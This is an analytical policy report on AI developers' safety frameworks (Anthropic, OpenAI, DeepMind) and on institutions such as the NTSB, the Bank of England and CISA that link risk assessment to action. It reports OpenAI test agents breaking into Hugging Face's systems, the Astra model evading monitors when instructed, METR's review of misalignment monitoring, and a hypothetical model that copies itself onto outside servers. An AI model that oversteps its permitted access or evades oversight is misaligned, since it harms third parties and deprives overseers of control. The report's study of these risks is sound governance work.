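Google DeepMind's early alerts work like the readiness stage of a flood plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and the company said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

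### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. From October 2024 it also had to show that each model was well short of a threshold, and if the result was unclear, it had to treat the threshold as crossed.

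On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations for weapons content, and more than 100 controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had published an outline of the safeguards in October 2024, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026).

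The company had also changed the policy twice that spring. On 31 March it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand by excluding all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state.

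Anthropic argued that the main danger was a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, because this could give many people dangerous help, while few employees were in a position to steal the model. This argument is sensible for weapons, but the timing made the commitment less convincing because outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard it had just replaced.

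### OpenAI's "High" biology rating in 2025

OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In February 2025 the company said that its models were on the cusp of this level. In June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, again as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology and banned accounts that misused it.

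The company therefore took about five months from its public warning to its first High release, and it had safeguards ready in time. During those months it also rewrote the framework. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one, because two executives could read "sufficiently" very differently and both claim to have followed the rule.

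### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating in 2026

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general instruction. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It announced the finding the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

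OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had built a complete attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute later supported the rating. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

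OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring safeguards added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work they covered. One part of the monitoring is a good small-scale example of a trigger-action plan. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

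This is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. OpenAI rated its own model as dangerous, told the public within a day, and delayed a valuable product. But part of its caution came from an actual break-in rather than the framework, much as New York's police took the 1993 plot more seriously after the World Trade Center bombing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

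OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, whereas its predecessor did so in 56 percent of them. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Someone else might have waited longer given the same results. The framework sets no pass mark, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI took only 27 days because it had prepared well or because the standard was easy to meet.

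OpenAI promised on 18 August to extend the framework to cover more of the training process. It did not announce a weaker standard during the episode.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

A year before the Astra rating, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined the framework line by line and sorted its provisions by strength, from those that allow an action to those that demand it. It found that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, in three of 24 categories, and demands no tests. The chief executive can reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group or decide without them.

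The analysis has two weaknesses. Coggins and colleagues base their finding partly on the framework being only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. They also write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board committee overseeing these decisions, but he had left that committee in September 2024.

The more serious finding is that the chief executive can overrule the advisers, which comes directly from the framework's text. OpenAI's response to Astra doesn't contradict this, because nobody could have used the framework to force the company to take the burdensome precautions it took. A different chief executive, or the same one with a rival about to release a similar model, could have decided otherwise.

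### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Astra let both companies release their models. A promise to stop is much harder to keep, and Anthropic removed its general promise to stop before having to act on it.

The change followed growing difficulty in applying a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. The company said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required a similar analysis only after a model crossed the threshold.

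Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new one separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from stricter recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. If AI can automate research, the industry recommendations include security strong enough to resist even well-funded states outside a shared safety regime. Anthropic's own plans include much closer monitoring of its AI development and research projects on how to achieve such security.

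Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a model that crosses the research threshold. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it still falls short of them. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation and may be the most likely. Anthropic does promise to "strongly consider" a pause when a delay isn't required.

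Anthropic also clarified the research threshold in April and revised it in July, adding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms would ordinarily grow ninefold in a year, at double speed it would grow 81-fold in that time. The July revision made clear that the threshold would not be met if AI were doing much of the work but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating.

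Even with these revisions, Anthropic soon concluded that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 10 November in a filing for its share sale, basing the conclusion on its expectations for future models and its rate of progress. A document dated the day before had stated that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But some of the policy's duties apply only to a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear which duties the November decision triggered.

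Anthropic also changed how it handles doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, it had to act unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. For automated research, it now acts if it determines that the threshold has been met. An uncertain test result that could have triggered safeguards in 2025 might not trigger them under the new rule.

On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation that he proposes (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay is good evidence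 that Anthropic's leaders are willing to give up some speed, but weaker evidence that the policy would make their successors do the same.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now relies heavily on risk reports, in which it presents its evidence and argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that such models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

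METR, the evaluation organisation, published a review of that part of the report on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and after seeing them it thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

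METR agreed that the risk was low because of limited model capability. That reason matters more than the agreement itself, because limited capability stops being a safeguard as models improve. Three weeks after the review, Anthropic announced that it expected future models to cross its research threshold. Someone who knew only that METR had agreed would not have known how soon its judgement could become outdated.

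METR could criticise the report but could not block a model. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, although the board and an independent trust must also approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not check whether the results were safe. Laws in California and the European Union have begun to cover parts of these policies, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to explain how it complies.

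### What happens when a competitor drops its safeguards

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow the release of a model with "critical risk". Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind has similarly warned that it may adopt some measures only if others do.

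These clauses have some justification, because if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, one company's restraint prevents less harm and may drive away customers whose payments fund its safety research. However, the clauses make every company's safeguards depend on those of the least careful company. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of keeping a safeguard, independently of one another, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one drops it and gives the others a reason to follow. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its competitor's are comparable.

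Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A developer may therefore believe that a competitor has broken a rule the competitor never adopted.

### Why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest a further problem, which Mengesha applies to AI. In a 2012 study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of volunteers could contribute money to avoid a disaster that would cost everyone in the group. When they knew how much they needed to contribute, most groups avoided the disaster. When they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Mengesha writes that uncertainty about the consequences of a disaster has the same effect, but groups in the study cooperated about as well when only the size of the loss was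 uncertain as when they knew both the loss and the amount needed.

Suppose ten developers need to spend 100 in total on safety to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 15. If the other nine have each spent 10, the last developer should spend 10 too, because this saves it 15. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any amount from 50 to 150. Each extra unit of spending reduces the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the developer that pays for it and 1.5 to all ten together. A unit costs 1, so spending is worthwhile for the group but not for any one developer.

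Much better forecasts could restore cooperation here. The range would have to shrink from 100 to less than 15 before each developer gained by contributing its share. Narrowing it to 50 would be an impressive scientific achievement but would not change any developer's decision. In a second experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg similarly found that reducing the uncertainty helped only when it became small enough.

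Unlike the volunteers in these games, AI developers gain market share when others hold back, which probably makes cooperation harder in practice. But developers can also agree on a threshold of their own, even when nobody knows where the real danger begins. If they all agreed to strengthen security at the same test score, and outsiders could check that score, each developer would have a definite point to watch.

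### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's main criticism is that these policies cover prevention within one company but not how several organisations would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself onto outside computers but be unable to improve itself further. The developer would want to find the copies, cloud companies would have to shut them down, and a government might need to order the shutdown. A policy that only covers when the developer may release a model would be little help at that point. The Hugging Face break-in was a milder case of the same problem, because the damage was on another company's systems.

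To fill this gap, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios of possible crises. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a dated plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act first. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

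Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance at government contracts. They could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Current policies carry no such financial penalty for inaction.

Nobody has yet tested the registry. Collecting plans is probably its most useful part, because it could expose a missing phone number or an unclear legal power long before a crisis. The penalties would be much harder to enforce. Someone would have to establish that a trigger had been met, which is already difficult for a single company with full access to its own model. Companies could also protect their bonds by filing vague triggers. Detailed plans would also help attackers, which is one reason to restrict access to the filings, as Mengesha suggests.

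### The developers' case for flexibility

Anthropic's experience gives it good reasons to want some freedom to change its rules. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this made teams run tests often rather than improve them. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late. It had also promised to show that its models were a sixfold increase in scale below a dangerous level, but its methods could not support such precise predictions. It had planned to tighten security once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but then decided that early forms of this ability did not justify the expense.

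A rule that nobody can follow, or that triggers a burdensome response to a minor danger, eventually loses support. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100 percent on one public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI had to build a new version because the model might already have been exposed to the answers.

Softer goals can produce results too. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It called this a public goal rather than a firm commitment, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, graded the result itself and did not have to delay a product to achieve it.

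These arguments justify changing how a company tests for a danger much more than changing what it must do once it finds one. The best reply is Anthropic's point that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. That point supports applying the same rule to all developers, which Anthropic favours, but it also implies that a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company most.

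Developers could still make their promises firmer without giving up the ability to change them. For example, they could apply a weaker standard only to models whose training begins after they announce the change. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 to the security standard in force before 14 May 2025, or explain publicly why it could not.

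## Institutions with both a duty to assess and a power to act

AI developers can rewrite their own commitments, and they judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. A government can instead give a public body both a duty to assess a risk and a mandate to act, meaning a legal duty or power to take or order defensive action after a risk assessment. Few bodies have both; most can study a danger but must then persuade someone else to act.

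The table arranges some established bodies by how tightly the law ties assessment to action.

| Link | What the recipient must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | US accident investigators' recommendations to companies |
| Advice that needs an answer | Act, or give reasons for not acting | The same investigators' recommendations to the US Transportation Secretary; the European Systemic Risk Board |
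| Power to direct | Obey, if the body decides to give an order | The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee |
| Automatic duty | Act by a deadline once the risk meets a set condition | The US catalogue of exploited software flaws |

### Advice that companies can ignore

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot order anyone to follow its advice. In September 2017, after a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida, the board asked six carmakers to stop people from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. Five replied. In February 2020, at a meeting about another fatal Autopilot crash, the board's chairman said that Tesla had still not answered after 881 days. Companies have no legal duty to reply to the board's recommendations.

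### Advice that needs an answer

The Transportation Secretary has less freedom, because the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to respond formally in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and to explain any refusal.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them as "acceptable", according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That is a high rate for a body that cannot give orders. But the board grades the responses itself, and the figure doesn't show how long closure takes. Closing a recommendation "usually takes several years", according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

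The average also hides the harder cases. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed 25 years of the board's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them because the FAA's action was unacceptable or because a later crash had led to a new recommendation. In 2016, for example, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter flights. It has since repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people. Recorders would have helped operators notice dangerous flying earlier, though they might not have prevented those deaths.

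The most recent test came after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made 50 recommendations. Nearly three dozen went to the FAA, which told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven and would finish more than half by the end of 2027. Some of its written replies were vague about how. In July 2026 the board's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the serious gaps (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). In December leading lawmakers announced a compromise bill that would require most aircraft in crowded airspace to carry systems that help pilots locate one another, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

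Some refusals are probably right. A former head of the FAA told Featherston and colleagues that the agency has to show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. An "unacceptable" grade from the NTSB therefore doesn't show that the FAA was wrong.

The European Systemic Risk Board applies a similar rule to finance. The European Union created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the whole financial system. It can send a government or regulator a formal recommendation, and the recipient must "act or explain". The board then grades the reply, including whether any reason for not acting is good enough.

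The European Systemic Risk Board can also issue warnings, and in September 2019 it published one to Germany about rising house prices and looser mortgage lending. In January 2022 the German regulator announced that banks would need extra capital against home loans. The main requirement took effect in February 2023, when German house prices had already been falling since mid-2022. The pandemic explains some of the delay, and no banking crisis followed, but a response that takes more than three years would come too late for a faster threat.

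### Power to direct

Britain gave its Financial Policy Committee legal powers in 2013. The committee, part of the Bank of England, must identify risks to the financial system and act to reduce them. It can direct the main financial regulators on certain matters, such as limits on mortgage lending. It also sets the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times so they can keep lending in bad ones.

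On 11 March 2020, the day the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, the committee cut the buffer from 1 percent to zero with immediate effect. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The people who assessed the danger could act on it the same day, and they didn't need to raise money because the banks had already built the buffer.

This order was easy to give because few banks object to a looser rule. Restricting lending during a boom is a better test. In June 2014 the committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times a borrower's income make up no more than 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages. This was a recommendation rather than a direction, but the regulators had to comply or explain publicly why not, and they applied the limit from October.

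A power to direct still depends on someone choosing to use it. An automatic duty removes most of that choice.

### Automatic duty: deadlines for fixing software

Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence of attacks and a remedy exists. Each entry gives federal civilian agencies a deadline to apply the remedy, so their managers do not have to decide whether the flaw deserves attention. Agencies are legally required to comply, although SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 directive that established the catalogue set no penalty for missing a deadline.

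The duty to meet deadlines seems to have made a difference. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used the security firm Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. When critical flaws had a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time, while other organisations, which are not bound by the deadline, fixed 34.2 percent. Across all deadlines, the average gap was about 15 percentage points.

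The scans covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and federal agencies may differ from other organisations in other ways. But being public bodies does not by itself explain why the agencies were faster, because government as a whole was slow to fix flaws. Edwards attributes that slowness to state and local authorities, which the directive does not bind.

If a legal duty raised the hospital network's response probability by the same amount, from 0.342 to 0.536, its first forecast would be worth about 25 a month instead of 16. Without the duty, even a perfect forecast would be worth only 24. But agencies that had such a duty still missed the deadline for almost half of the most urgent flaws.

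On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites attackers' growing use of AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. The new deadlines depend on whether a system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026) reports that, for the most serious combinations of these factors, agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet. Agencies must also check some systems for signs that attackers have already broken in.

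The directive also lets agencies do less. Other flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait for the next major upgrade. At one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. This is sensible when there are too few engineers to fix everything. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon figures showing that organisations in general fully fixed 26 percent of the catalogued flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The number of cases had grown by 78 percent, while teams closed the ones they reached about as quickly as before.

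CISA has since used the short deadlines. On 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had given agencies until 29 October to deal with flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls a three-day limit "extremely aggressive" and points out that it assumes a patch or workaround exists. The measured compliance figures all predate the new timetable, so they don't show how many agencies can keep up with it.

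Sistany notes that the clock starts when CISA lists a flaw or when an agency's own systems record it, whichever comes first. A rule that penalises people for what they know usually tempts them to look less, but the temptation is weaker here because most agencies' systems report automatically to a dashboard that CISA can see. CISA had less visibility before the new directive, which made many agencies stop blocking the internet addresses from which CISA scans their systems, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

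### How these institutions fail

A mandate to act does not help if the body that holds it defers to the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let airlines keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. Investigators for a US House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight, including its delegation of much of its certification work to Boeing employees.

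The opposite fault is over-caution. Officials with the power to protect people can often forbid things, and they may use that power to block a defence. In February 2020 American laboratories could not use their own COVID-19 tests without emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. The government's test kits had a faulty component, so for several weeks the country could test very few people. The agency began letting qualified laboratories use their own tests on 29 February. Its concern about bad tests was reasonable, as the faulty kits showed, but it gave too little weight to the harm from having almost no tests.

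An institution's remit can also be too narrow. In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the danger from pension funds that used borrowed money to invest in government bonds. It could direct the bank regulators but not the pensions regulator. In September 2022 bond prices fell sharply, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, and their selling pushed prices down further. The Bank stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks.

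Even the duty to assess can have gaps. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Many of the worst AI risks are likely to fall outside these limits or to have no agreed probability.

Governments also abolish institutions when the danger seems to have passed. The White House has repeatedly built and dismantled offices for biological threats. George W. Bush's administration dropped a small health security office in 2001 and rebuilt the role after that autumn's anthrax attacks. Barack Obama's administration merged its successor into other offices in 2009, then set up a new one after the West African Ebola epidemic. Donald Trump's administration folded that one into a larger office in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19. The 2018 merger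 left nobody at the White House whose main job was pandemics, though a former official who ran the larger office argued, perhaps correctly, that the merger had kept the expertise and removed duplication.

Congress tried to end the cycle in 2022 by passing a law that created a permanent pandemic office. The law could not make a president fill the office's posts, and in 2025 Trump's second administration left it almost without staff.

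The International Health Regulations have lasted longer, partly because they require less of governments once a threat is known. Under them, 196 countries must assess possible international health emergencies within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of a positive assessment. The WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend a response, but governments can ignore the recommendations. The WHO declared an emergency for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, before the month that Britain's inquiry called lost.

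Even the firm duties are hard to enforce. By the 2012 deadline, only about one country in five reported having built basic surveillance and response systems. Governments agreed in 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the change in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop the release of an AI model without a dedicated regulator. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the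 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

The episode shows that a government can act quickly and forcefully on AI. The Commerce Department used existing law to act against a leading American company. But export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, not to judge whether a model is safe to release at home. A standing procedure would have set out in advance what evidence justifies a withdrawal, who reviews it, how the developer can appeal and what it must fix before the model returns. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

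Without such a procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal was a good response to a real danger, an overreaction or a way to put pressure on a company. Other developers cannot tell what would bring the same treatment, so they have little reason to prepare the right safeguards. The government may also find it harder to repeat the action once the officials who improvised it have left.

### Where AI bodies stand

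Most public AI bodies are still advisory. The table uses the same scale as before. The three proposals before Congress would take effect only if lawmakers passed them.

| Body or measure | What it does | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models with developers' cooperation and publishes findings | Advice only |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements and develops standards | Advice only |
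| White House accord, September 2026 | Signatories promise safety teams and outside auditors | Advice only |
| EU AI Office | Supervises the largest models, with powers to test, fine and restrict | Power to direct |
| FRONTIER Act | Would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Power to direct |
| SAFE AI Act | Would add government evaluators inside companies and liability for harm | Power to direct |
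| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before an advanced model's release | Power to direct, with a ban until approval |

The British institute's tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, which shows that an adviser can be useful. But Britain set up the institute without legal powers, so it depends on developers for access and on others to respond to its findings. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, began in a similar position.

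The White House accord sets deadlines but imposes no legal duty. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor who finds a serious fault will be in roughly the same position as the NTSB when it wrote to Tesla, though the companies may listen more carefully to a firm they chose and pay. Being paid by the companies may also make the auditor less independent.

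The EU AI Office has the strongest mandate in force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. An independent scientific panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The European Commission, acting through the office, can then demand information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. However, an alert permits the Commission to act but does not require it to, so officials could leave a well-founded warning unanswered while they weigh a trade dispute or a company's threat to leave the European market.

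*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting harm from AI, partly so that existing regulators could act on the reports and lawmakers could see where nobody had the authority to act. A state law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not give the office the power to withdraw a model.

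According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If the regulator has only a power to block and does nothing, the model goes on sale, whereas the MONITOR Act, sponsored by Senator Adam Schiff, would keep an advanced model off the market until the regulator approved it. That would make neglect much less dangerous but over-caution more harmful, because an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model, or one that defenders need, just by being slow.

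The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to solving the visibility problem that Sistany describes. If a law required action whenever a developer found a dangerous capability, the developer could avoid the duty by testing less. Evaluators inside the company would give the government its own record of the test results, much as CISA's dashboard does. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin, whereas in 2026 OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be dangerous.

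None of these bodies or bills creates a fully automatic duty like CISA's. One reason is that a software flaw usually has a known remedy, while a dangerous model may not. An automatic duty would probably work best for easy early steps. For example, if a model scored above a fixed threshold on a test, a rule could require the developer to notify the regulator within a day and tighten access to the model within three days. People would still decide whether to withdraw the model.

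Such a decision would also need more than one agency. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as shutting down computing facilities, against a set of imagined AI crises. For biological and cyber attacks, existing institutions could supply some of the needed capabilities. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI system, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and call the results preliminary. A country can still check whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown, even if it can't predict when it will need one.

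### Why some assessors should not be enforcers

Giving one body both jobs shortens the path from warning to action, but it can make the warnings less informed, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to someone who can punish them. In 1975 the FAA began a scheme for pilots and controllers to report near misses, but many distrusted it because the FAA could also take away their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports the following year, and it removes names before sharing them. AI developers may similarly tell a testing institute more than they would tell a regulator, particularly about failures they are not legally required to disclose.

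An assessor may also need to criticise the enforcer. The NTSB was originally part of the Transportation Department, and Congress made it independent in 1974. It could hardly have examined the FAA's part in the Washington collision as freely if it still reported to the same Secretary as the FAA.

Separating assessment from the power to act also protects estimates from bias. Officials who would have to order an expensive response have a motive to believe that the danger is small, as American leaders may have done over Berlin and Korea. An analyst who does not have to give the order can report a 30 percent risk without having to defend a shutdown. A regulator that wants more power, however, has a reason to exaggerate the danger. An outside assessor can correct either error in public, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

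The drawback of separation is that each body can wait for the other to act, and an assessor that bears no consequences for false alarms may recommend too much. The law can address both problems without merging the bodies. It can keep the assessor independent and require one named enforcer to respond to its findings by a deadline, publish the reasons for any refusal and take a modest precaution in the meantime. The deadline would have to suit the threat. The 90 days the Transportation Secretary has to respond are reasonable for a change to cockpit equipment, but if a regulator had taken that long to answer a warning about Astra in August 2026, its reply would have come two months after the release.

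## AI cyber and biological threats, from forecast to response

Experts have warned about AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted biological weapons for long enough that their warnings can be compared with the response. The cyber record is fuller because criminals and states have used AI in real attacks. The biological record consists of forecasts, a laboratory trial and some unfinished rules, with no known attack.

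### Cyber forecasts from 2024 to 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mostly by improving methods attackers already used. It expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for example with fake emails free of the usual spelling mistakes, and to give little or no help with moving through a network after a break-in. The NCSC assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough in those two years.

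In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the agency judged that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" in that period and that skilled people would still have to take part. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time further. It also judged that technical surprise was "likely."

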